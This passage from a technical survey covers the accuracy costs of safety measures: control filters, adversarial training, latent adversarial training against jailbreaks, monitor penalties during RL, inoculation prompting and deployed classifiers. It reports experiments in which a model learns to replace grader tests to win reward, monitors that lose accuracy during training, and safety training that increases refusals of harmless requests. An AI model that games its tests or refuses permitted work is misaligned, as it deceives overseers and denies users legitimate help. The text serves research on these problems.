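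A filter also overrides safe actions if its designer sets the threat level too high. If a filter assumes a wet road, where braking slows a car by 5 metres per second every second, it will make a car travelling at 20 metres per second start braking 40 metres from an obstacle. On a dry road where the brakes are 60% stronger, 25 metres would be enough. In the blimp simulation, the filter allowed for wind of up to 0.5 metres per second, a quarter of the blimp's speed. It would keep the same distance from obstacles on a calm day.

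Approximations can also enlarge the failure set. Borquez and colleagues compared their filters with a conventional control barrier function. The conventional function treated a larger region as unsafe than necessary, and the flight scored worse on its performance objective. Chen and colleagues merged the constraints for all their obstacles and walls into one smooth function to save computing time. If the four walls count as separate constraints, this could make an obstacle up to 20% larger in every direction, although the effect is much smaller where only one constraint is close to its limit.

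Some filters can loosen their safety constraints as they collect data. Oh and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Akametalu and colleagues that does this by learning how strong the disturbances are. Such a filter could correct an exaggerated estimate of the wind, but it could not learn that a forbidden zone is harmless, because it never lets the agent enter.

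## Adversarial training and its cost on ordinary inputs

A safety filter can catch a dangerous action because the danger depends on things it can measure, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a wall. A photograph that an attacker has altered may look the same as the original, so developers often train the model itself to withstand the change. The usual method, adversarial training, minimises the loss on the most harmful version of each input:

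$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le e}\mathcal L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and the attack radius $e$ is the threat level. The radius usually limits each pixel separately, so $e=8/255$ lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Unlike worst-case training over distributions, which reweights the examples, adversarial training changes the examples themselves. At $e=0$ the attacker can't change the input, so the objective is the ordinary loss.

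Training approximates the inner maximum by taking several gradient steps on the pixels, each time cutting the change back to the permitted size. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write that this typically makes training more than ten times slower, though they cite later methods that avoid most of the extra time.

Accuracy on clean images also falls. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at five radii. Clean accuracy fell from 95.1% with ordinary training to 93.1% at a radius of 1/255, 88.5% at 4/255 and 84.1% at 8/255, a loss of 11 points at the largest radius. Training at that radius raised accuracy under attacks of the same size from zero to 43.1%.

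### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple distribution on which adversarial training still lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, however much data the developer collects. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is $\eta y$ plus standard normal noise, where $\eta$ is small.

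With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training relies on the weak features because together they predict the label better than the strong one does.

An attacker with a radius of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature has a magnitude of 1, so the same attack hardly affects it.

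No classifier can be highly accurate on both clean and attacked inputs from this distribution. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of clean inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, so the classifier can follow it on at most a fifth of those. On the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right, the attacker can reverse the weak features. These inputs then look the same as clean inputs of the other class with a wrong strong feature, so the classifier follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of them. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most about 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a clean error rate of $\delta$ limits accuracy under attack to $19\delta$, for any number of training examples.

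Adversarial training at this radius produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and gets 95% accuracy on both kinds of input. If a classifier adds up the features with weights $w_i$, the worst attack shifts each feature by $e$ against the sign of its weight. A weak feature with a positive weight then contributes $w_i(\eta-e)$ to the correct answer on average. Once $e$ reaches $\eta$, the feature only adds noise or does harm, so training sets its weight to zero.

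The premium does not grow evenly with the radius. With the logistic loss and the numbers above, the accuracies are approximately:

| Attack radius | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| $\eta/2$ | 97.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| $3\eta/4$ | 87.8% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| $\eta$ | 66.9% | 95% | 95% |
| $2\eta$ | 0.6% | 95% | 95% |

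Adversarial training with a radius of half $\eta$ lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while training with a radius of $\eta$ lowers it by almost five points. If attackers can manage only half of $\eta$, a developer who trains for the full $\eta$ also loses accuracy on attacked inputs, getting 95% instead of 97.9%.

### Costs that more data can remove

Real images may not resemble this distribution. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that people give the same answer before and after an imperceptible change to a photograph. People are therefore both accurate and robust classifiers, so the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs should disappear with enough data and a flexible enough model. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that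 people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

When data are limited, adversarial training can raise the clean error even if every altered example has the right label. Raghunathan and colleagues show this for linear regression with more coefficients than examples, where training picks the smallest coefficients that fit. Suppose the first two true coefficients are 1 and 0, and the data give no information about either. Training sets both to 0, which is right for the second. Adding an example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1 changes both coefficients to 0.5, the smallest values that fit. This moves the first coefficient closer to its true value but the second further away. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. Enough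 varied examples would determine both coefficients and remove the error.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled data. Tsipras and colleagues had seen adversarial training improve clean accuracy when examples were few and lower it relative to ordinary training when there were more, most clearly on handwritten digits. Both patterns could be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, in a simple model, the gap caused by training against weak attacks first widens and then closes as data accumulate. If the attacks are strong enough to change the right answer, the gap remains.

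Robust self-training uses unlabelled data to reduce the gap. The developer first trains an ordinary model, lets it label a large set of unlabelled images, and then runs adversarial training on all the images. This pulls the robust model's predictions towards the ordinary model's. Raghunathan and colleagues tested it with 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks of radius 8/255:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
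|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled images also help ordinary training, which reaches 96.4% with them, so that is the fair baseline. The loss in clean accuracy falls from 7.9 points to 4.6. For rotations and shifts of the image, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. A good classifier should ignore small rotations anyway, so training against them also helps on clean images.

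Recent models trained to resist pixel attacks still lose considerable accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust ImageNet models are 8.5 to 20 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture, at a radius of only 4/255. But 29 of its 30 robust ImageNet models used no additional training data, so these figures do not show how much of the gap more data would close. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists fragile but predictive features as a leading explanation for the gap, and extra unlabelled data as one remedy.

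### A separate weight on robustness

Plain adversarial training never shows the model a clean image unless the clean image happens to be the worst case. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, separates the two aims. An attack succeeds either because the model was already wrong on the clean image or because the image lies too close to a boundary between classes. The loss has one term for each:

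$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L(f(x),y)+w\max_{\|x'-x\|\le e}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The second term penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and altered images, whether or not they are correct. Setting either $w$ or $e$ to zero gives ordinary training. (The paper writes the second term with cross-entropy. In that form $e=0$ is not neutral, because the cross-entropy of a prediction with itself is still positive and falls as the model becomes more confident.)

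Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255:

| Weight $w$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight grows, each further increase adds less protection per point of clean accuracy lost. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 improves overall accuracy if attackers alter more than about 14% of the images, but for an increase from 1 to 5 that threshold is about 47%. The choice of weight hardly matters on handwritten digits, because clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the same range.

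Developers may not need a separate weight to get these results. Hou and Liu cite evidence that plain adversarial training achieves similar trade-offs when the developer changes the radius. Their own model, trained this way at a radius of 4/255, had 88.5% clean accuracy and 36.6% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, close to the TRADES result at a weight of 0.2. Results at small weights also seem sensitive to the details of training. When Hou and Liu ran TRADES with what appears to be the same weight, accuracy under attack was only 3.3%.

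Developers concerned about random disturbances, such as sensor noise, can train on random changes instead of the worst ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that training on random changes kept clean accuracy higher than adversarial training did. In most cases, though, adversarial training gave better protection even against random changes, the threat that the other method was designed for.

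### Models that receive the threat level as an input

A radius fixed during training applies to every later input. Hou and Liu instead built a network that takes the radius as an input, so the operator can change it at run time. At several layers, the network multiplies its internal features by $1+\Gamma(e)$ and adds $B(e)$, where a small additional network computes $\Gamma$ and $B$ from the radius. All other weights are the same at every radius. During training, Hou and Liu draw a radius at random for each example, with extra probability on zero, and attack the example at that radius. The additional network adds 4.6% to the number of parameters and less than 0.1% to the computation for each image.

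The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when the setting matches the actual attack:

| Attack radius | Ordinary training | Fixed radius of 8/255 | Separate model for each radius | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 84.07% | 95.09% | 93.85% |
| 1/255 | 57.86% | 80.27% | 86.80% | 87.46% |
| 2/255 | 8.94% | 75.82% | 79.28% | 80.49% |
| 4/255 | 0.14% | 65.71% | 65.51% | 66.36% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 43.10% | 43.10% | 45.16% |

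With the setting at zero, the model loses 1.2 points of accuracy on clean images instead of 11. Some loss remains because the shared weights also have to work for attacked images. The operator therefore cannot recover the ordinary model by choosing zero, even though it is the setting for clean images.

The remaining drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs is larger on harder tasks. With the same network, it was 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 5.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A wider network reduced the Tiny-ImageNet drop to 1.4 points, but its accuracy under attacks of 8/255 was only 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained at that radius alone.

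The operator also has to know the threat level. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 11.7% if the setting is zero and the attack is 8/255, and 87.4% if the setting is 8/255 and the image is clean. If the operator has to use one of these two settings for all images, the higher one gives better overall accuracy when attackers alter more than about 16% of them. Hou and Liu leave automatic estimation of the threat level to future work.

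### Fine-tuning anchored to the original model

Many developers start from a model that already works well and want to make it robust without losing what it can do. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) studied models that help robots and vehicles locate themselves. Such a model turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and looks for the most similar descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. On four benchmarks, attacks of only 1/255 reduced the share of correct first matches to 0.2% or less.

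Their fine-tuning loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}+\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the model's original training loss on clean images. The second requires an attacked photograph $x'$ to match a photograph of the right place better than photographs of other places. The third, the anchor, keeps the new model's descriptor of the attacked photograph close to the original model's descriptor of the clean one, so it rewards both robustness and staying near the original. Without an attack, it penalises any change in the descriptor.

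Kira and colleagues compared this with plain adversarial training, which had no anchor and a slightly different ranking loss. The table gives the fall in correct first matches on clean photographs, in percentage points, for one of their two models, SuperVLAD:

| Test set | Fine-tuning without attacks | Anchored | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 0 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| MSLS | 2.8 | 9.4 | 22.7 |
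| SPED | 1.8 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Nordland | 6.5 | 17.0 | 34.9 |

The first column shows that part of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself rather than the attacks. On average, the anchored model scored ten points higher than the plain one on clean inputs. Both scored about 46% under attacks of 2/255, but under attacks of 4/255 the anchored model scored 22.8% and the plain one 32.0%. Results for the second model, BoQ, followed a similar pattern.

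In an ablation that held the ranking loss fixed, removing the anchor lowered clean matches on MSLS from 60.4% to 50.0% and raised matches under attacks of 4/255 from 10.3% to 19.8%. The anchor thus preserves clean accuracy partly by giving up protection against larger attacks.

Before running experiments, Kira and colleagues set a limit of 5 points on the loss they would accept on clean inputs, measured on a validation set from two cities. If no version of the model met this limit, they would keep the original. Plain adversarial training never met it, but the anchored models did, with losses of 4.6 and 4.7 points. However, the same models lost 17 to 24 points on SPED and Nordland, where season and lighting differ greatly from the training data, so meeting the limit on the validation set did not keep losses within it under other conditions.

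### Latent adversarial training

For language models, the usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model comply with a request it should refuse. Searching for such prompts during training is slow, so latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations instead. It finds a vector $v$ that, when added to those activations, makes the model comply with a harmful request, and then trains the model to refuse with $v$ still added.

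A model can satisfy this objective by refusing everything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, therefore add a term for harmless prompts. With $\theta_0$ for the original model, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x_{\text{harmful}},v)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{harmless}})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{harmless}},v)\big)$$

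The second term compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the original model's answer. The new model's probabilities are computed with $v$ in place, but users will run the model without $v$, so the formula controls its ordinary behaviour only indirectly.

Earlier methods used a single vector at each step. Chen and colleagues learn many at once and choose them to shift the model's later activations strongly and in different directions. Some vectors lead to role-play, and others to code or other languages. In the table, the jailbreak score is an average over seven kinds of attack, and lower is better. The refusals are for prompts from OR-Bench, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests. Capability is the average score on tests of science, maths and truthfulness.

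| Model | Training | Jailbreak score | Harmless prompts refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4 |
| | Many vectors | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8 |
| | Four earlier methods | 8.7–10.2 | 15.4–21.5% | 74.0–75.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9 |
| | Many vectors | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1 |
| | Four earlier methods | 6.3–7.2 | 27.4–38.4% | 61.5–63.0 |
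| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1 |
| | Many vectors | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3 |
| | Four earlier methods | 10.9–12.7 | 3.3–4.7% | 56.4–57.3 |

The new method greatly improved protection but slightly reduced capability, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. In a separate comparison of general answers, the new models beat the originals 47.6% to 48.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

Refusals of harmless borderline requests changed much more, roughly doubling for Qwen and Llama and more than tripling for Mistral, although Chen and colleagues describe over-refusal as low. The new method caused fewer of these refusals than all four earlier ones on Qwen and Llama, but all five made every model refuse more. A developer who looked only at the capability scores would miss most of the effect on ordinary inputs.

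### What closeness on sampled prompts guarantees

The KL term does limit refusals on the prompts it covers. Suppose the original model never refuses a certain prompt, and the divergence between the two models' complete answers to it is $\kappa$. If the new model refuses with probability $q$, then $\kappa$ is at least $-\log(1-q)$, which gives

$$q\le 1-e^{-\kappa}$$

At $\kappa=0.02$ the new model refuses at most 2% of the time. The same limit holds for averages over many prompts.

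However, the average can stay low even when the new model fails badly on a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one harmless prompt in a thousand asks about poisonous garden plants, and the new model refuses 99% of those. The divergence on each of them can be as low as about 4.6, which adds only 0.005 to the average. If the sample contains no such prompts, training does not penalise these refusals at all.

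The choice of prompts for a consistency term can greatly affect how often the model refuses harmless requests. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) measures this effect for a KL consistency term. When the term covered only harmless prompts, the model refused 2.5% of ordinary instructions and 4.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests written to look unsafe. When it covered only harmful prompts, the rates were 46.5% and 61.4%. Training on harmful prompts had made the model refuse harmless ones too, and nothing in the loss prevented this.

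Developers try to cover the most likely failures by including borderline prompts in training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies its KL term to general instructions and XSTest prompts, using answers from the original model. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 OR-Bench prompts for training, then tested on other OR-Bench prompts. Refusals still rose, even though the test resembled the training sample. Borderline requests from an unrelated source would be a harder test.

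The image models failed similarly on Nordland, since the anchor covered only photographs from the training data. Kira and colleagues suggest applying it to unlabelled photographs from the place where the model will be used, which is possible because the anchor needs no labels. The theory behind robust self-training supports this. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise, the robust model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, but the proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs from the test distribution.

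## Corrections triggered by a detector

Training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks also made it refuse more harmless requests, because the training changed how the model answers everyone. A developer can instead leave the model as it is and add a detector that looks for the threat. The system blocks the answer, lowers the reward or drops the training example if the detector fires, and otherwise leaves answers and training unchanged.

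Most detectors give each item a score and fire when the score passes a threshold. The neutral setting, which leaves training unchanged, is a threshold so high that the detector never fires. A perfect detector would not need this setting, because it would never fire when the threat is absent and would only add computing time. Real detectors raise false alarms, which determine how much the fix reduces performance when the threat is absent. They also miss some threats, and a fix that depends on the detector gives no protection against those.

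### False alarms when the threat is rare

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the harmful share of the blocked requests is

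$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

With the same 100 harmful requests and the same detection rate, lower false-alarm rates give:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 66% |

The detector in the first row blocks 5,000 of the million requests even if none of them is harmful, because the number of false alarms hardly depends on whether the threat exists. If 100 requests are harmful, blocking is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one of them outweighs the annoyance to about 53 innocent users. It clearly does when the harmful requests are for instructions on making a nerve agent, but not when they are for rude jokes.

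### What a false alarm does to training

A false alarm in deployment spoils one answer. In training it can affect the whole group of answers to the same problem, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others'. Take 16 attempts at a programming problem, four of them right. Each attempt earns 0.5 for correct formatting, and a right one earns another 3. A monitor wrongly flags one of the right answers as cheating. The developer can subtract a penalty of 3 from its reward, or discard it so that it plays no part in the update. The resulting advantages are:

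| Response to the false alarm | Other right answers | Wrong answers | Flagged right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Penalty | 2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Discarding | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0 |

When the detector flags a correct answer by mistake, a penalty teaches the model to avoid that answer, whereas discarding it only loses a training example. The difference is larger when all 16 attempts are wrong. Discarding one answer then has no effect, but penalizing it causes the jump described earlier for groups with equal rewards. The flagged answer gets an advantage of −3.87, and the group's entire training signal comes from the false alarm.

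Over a whole run, random false alarms leave the average reward difference between right and wrong answers at 3 but make the rewards more variable. If the model solves 20% of problems, dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the learning signal by about 20% when the monitor flags 10% of innocent answers, and about 34% when it flags 30%. Discarding the flagged answers instead also preserves the difference, but removes 10% or 30% of the data.

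### An experiment on cheating in programming tasks

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared penalties and discarding in an environment where a small model learned to cheat without being asked to. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 medium or hard LeetCode problems. The environment graded each answer by calling a test function named in the prompt. A deliberate flaw let an answer replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

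The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed only its own version of the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. When it trained with the loophole and no intervention, the model discovered the trick in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of their answers to new problems, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

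The experiment used several monitors. The exact monitor checked each answer against the real tests, so it always identified hacks correctly. To imitate weaker monitors, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of its verdicts at random. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations, and set its threshold for 5% false alarms. The last monitor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge. Each combination of monitor and response had three runs with different random seeds:

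| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with penalty | Result with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | About 0% of answers hacked | 0.9% of answers hacked |
| Degraded | 90% | 15% of answers hacked on average, one run in three taken over by hacking | More hacking than with the penalty |
| Degraded | 70% | Less hacking than with discarding, but more learning lost | More hacking, less learning lost |
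| Probe | About 80% with the penalty | 0% of answers hacked | One run in three taken over |
| Judge | About 50% | Some protection, much learning lost | Two runs in three taken over, much learning lost |

Across all monitors, only one run with a penalty ended with more than 20% of answers hacked, compared with four runs with discarding, out of the same number of runs for each method. The probe did better than the more accurate 90% monitor, perhaps because the probe also reacted to early signs of a hack. But each combination had only three runs, so one unlucky seed can reverse such a ranking.

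In the run that failed with the 90% monitor, the penalty was too small. A hack earned 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, an average of 0.8. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average on problems the model couldn't solve. To remove this incentive, the penalty has to exceed $3/d$, where $d$ is the detection rate. That threshold is 3.3 at 90% and 4.3 at 70%. A weaker monitor therefore needs a larger penalty, although it also raises more false alarms. The researchers suggest that a penalty of 4 would probably have prevented the failure but would also have punished innocent answers more severely.

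Discarding flagged answers failed in a different way. In one run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all answers, so each update had only a small batch. Right answers were scarce, so the few hacks the probe missed dominated what remained.

### The learning lost to false alarms

The researchers measured coding ability on problems without the loophole, where the untrained model solved about 12%. Models trained with less accurate monitors learned less. Monitor accuracy correlated with the final coding score at 0.83 with discarding and 0.75 with penalties. At an average monitor accuracy of 75%, discarding gave scores 2.3 points higher than penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This fits the arithmetic above, in which penalising a false alarm does more damage than discarding it.

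The judge did particularly badly. It caught about 85–95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy was only about 50%, so it must have flagged many answers that weren't hacks.

With the exact monitor, both responses produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this, and wonder whether ordinary training encourages a similar bad habit that the monitor suppresses. Their significance test compares scores problem by problem after averaging over the three seeds, so it shows that these particular models differ, but not that new training runs would differ in the same direction.

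None of these results measures how much a monitor changes training when the loophole is absent, because the researchers used monitors only where the loophole existed. Their comparison runs without the loophole had no monitor. A complete test needs four runs, including the missing one with a monitor and no loophole. With the exact monitor, every gradient step in that run would match the baseline's, because no answer could count as a hack and the monitor would never fire.

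The runs with the probe and a penalty come closest to the missing test of an imperfect monitor. Each contained at most three hacks among about 51,000 answers, so nearly every flag was a false alarm. At 80% accuracy, the probe must have penalised roughly a fifth of the innocent answers. *Steering RL Training* nevertheless concludes that an imperfect monitor can suppress hacking and leave coding ability similar to that of a model trained without the loophole. If so, the loss of coding ability can be modest even with many false alarms. But hacking could still earn reward in these runs, so they can't replace a test of the monitor without the loophole.

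### The same loophole with ten seeds

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a larger study, with ten seeds, 400 steps, and added environments for medical advice and short biographies. Discarding hacks with the exact monitor had nearly eliminated them in the first experiment, but it failed in four of ten runs in this study.

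The failure arose because the monitor's definition of a hack covered only answers that both had wrong code and replaced the tests. Correct answers that replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so replacing tests spread until hacks became common. Even a monitor that applies its definition without error can be too narrow if the developer's definition leaves out behaviour that leads to the threat.

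Penalties based on more realistic monitors failed in most runs. The new probe was trained on general examples of deception instead of hacks in this environment, and penalties based on it left coding ability slightly below that of the untrained model. The first experiment's probe was trained on the same kind of hacks it had to catch, but a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have those examples.

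False alarms also caused harm that a coding score would not show. In one run with a low threshold, the model never started hacking, but the probe flagged about 60% of its answers early on. By the end, the probe flagged almost none, because the penalties had changed the activations it measures. When Wong and colleagues tested it on known hacks, it caught 48% of them, compared with 89% before. A detector that fires too often during training can therefore become worse at catching a real threat later.

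Some versions of the penalty dropped the threshold and reduced every answer's reward in proportion to its detector score. Almost every answer then lost some reward, which removed the main advantage of using a detector. When the maximum penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into useless output, such as code that made no attempt at the problem. In the collapse that Wong and colleagues examine most closely, nearly all the flagged answers were false positives.

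They conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. The comparison again lacks monitored runs in an environment without the loophole.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer without a reliable detector can treat every training example alike. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then remove it when the model goes into use. If the training data contain programs that pass only the visible test, for example, the instruction is to write such programs. The model can then learn to cheat when asked, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat in general.

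The neutral setting is to add no instruction. Since the instruction otherwise goes into every prompt, it changes training even if no example shows the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues offer a rough model of the effect. For any trait, such as cheating or politeness,

$$T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}}=k\,\big(T_{\text{data}}-T_{\text{prompted}}\big)$$

The left side is the change in the trait under ordinary prompts. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the trait's level in the training data, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is its level when the original model gets the instruction. The factor $k$ is the share of the training effect that carries over to ordinary prompts, and it was close to 1 in a small test.

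Suppose the model's cheating starts at 5 on a scale of 100, cheating is at 80 in the training data, and the instruction alone raises the model's cheating to 60. With $k=1$, ordinary training would raise it to 80 and inoculated training would raise it to 25. If the instruction alone raised cheating to 80, the model would have nothing left to learn and training would leave it at 5. In the experiments, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour did tend to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

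On clean data, the same formula predicts over-correction. If cheating is at 5 in the data and the instruction raises it to 60, training pushes cheating as low as it can go. Less cheating is fine in itself, but the model learns it from thousands of examples in which a good answer follows a request for bad behaviour, so it may learn to ignore instructions. A stronger instruction would make the contradiction between request and answer worse.

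Inoculation prompting is one of the few fixes here that researchers have tested directly on clean data. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in any of their four settings. General instruction following did not change after training on clean programming data, but it declined after training on civil replies from Reddit.

The instruction can also suppress a trait the developer wants. In one small experiment, the training answers were both empathetic and playful, and the aim was to teach only empathy. Asking for playfulness during training prevented the model from learning either trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. The method worked almost perfectly when the aim was to teach playfulness but not brevity.

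Protection varied with the wording of the instruction. When the training data consisted entirely of cheating programs, two of four instructions produced a model that wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

In the LeetCode experiment, where the model generated its own training answers, inoculation gave only modest protection. Some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost constant hacking, and the instruction that protected best also lowered coding ability the most. Inoculation does not discourage hacking during training, when nearly every inoculated run hacked. This may explain some of the lost ability, since a model that spends training replacing the tests gets less practice at solving problems.

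Inoculation may be better at stopping cheating from spreading into other bad behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that inoculated models that had learned to hack scored about the same on tests of broader misalignment as models that had never learned to. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently, found no significant change on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. On a third test, their inoculated models gave slightly, but not significantly, more harmful answers. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment that reappears in particular contexts, so ordinary prompts may miss some problems.

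*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) combines inoculation with a detector. Most examples in its training data show a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together, such as technically precise answers that give harmful financial advice. The developer picks out a few examples that are almost certainly clean, gives them a variety of ordinary prompts, and inoculates the rest. When the clean group was 5% of the examples, repeated to make up a quarter of training, models kept more of the wanted behaviour and showed less of the unwanted one than with plain inoculation.

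Misclassifying bad examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, but inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. Even when half of the inoculated examples were clean, models kept most of the wanted behaviour, and the unwanted behaviour stayed rare on average under ordinary prompts. A false alarm does much less harm here than in training with penalties, so a developer can inoculate whenever there is doubt about an example.

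### Classifiers that guard deployed models

Several companies put detectors around models that are already in use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules, the constitution. The classifiers check both requests and answers, and the chatbot's own parameters do not change.

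*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested its system on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The system increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The extra refusals amount to only 19 conversations, so with sampling error the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A probe checks every exchange using activations that the chatbot computes anyway, and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system refuses only if the combined score of the two is high enough. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Most of the probe's false alarms therefore use some extra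 compute but do not affect the user.

The trial was a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers score real requests but do not act on them. A developer can use one to estimate the premium before any user has to pay it. The paper compares four designs, with cost relative to the first:

| Design | Requests refused | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
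| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 5.1 |

In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the designs, the new system refuses 0.05% of requests and the original refuses 0.073%, a reduction of about a third. The new system refuses more than either of the intermediate designs. The paper also contrasts the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original, which exaggerates the improvement because the 0.38% is an increase per conversation, and a conversation can contain many requests. The reduction in added computation is much larger. If the original adds 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the new system adds less than 1%.

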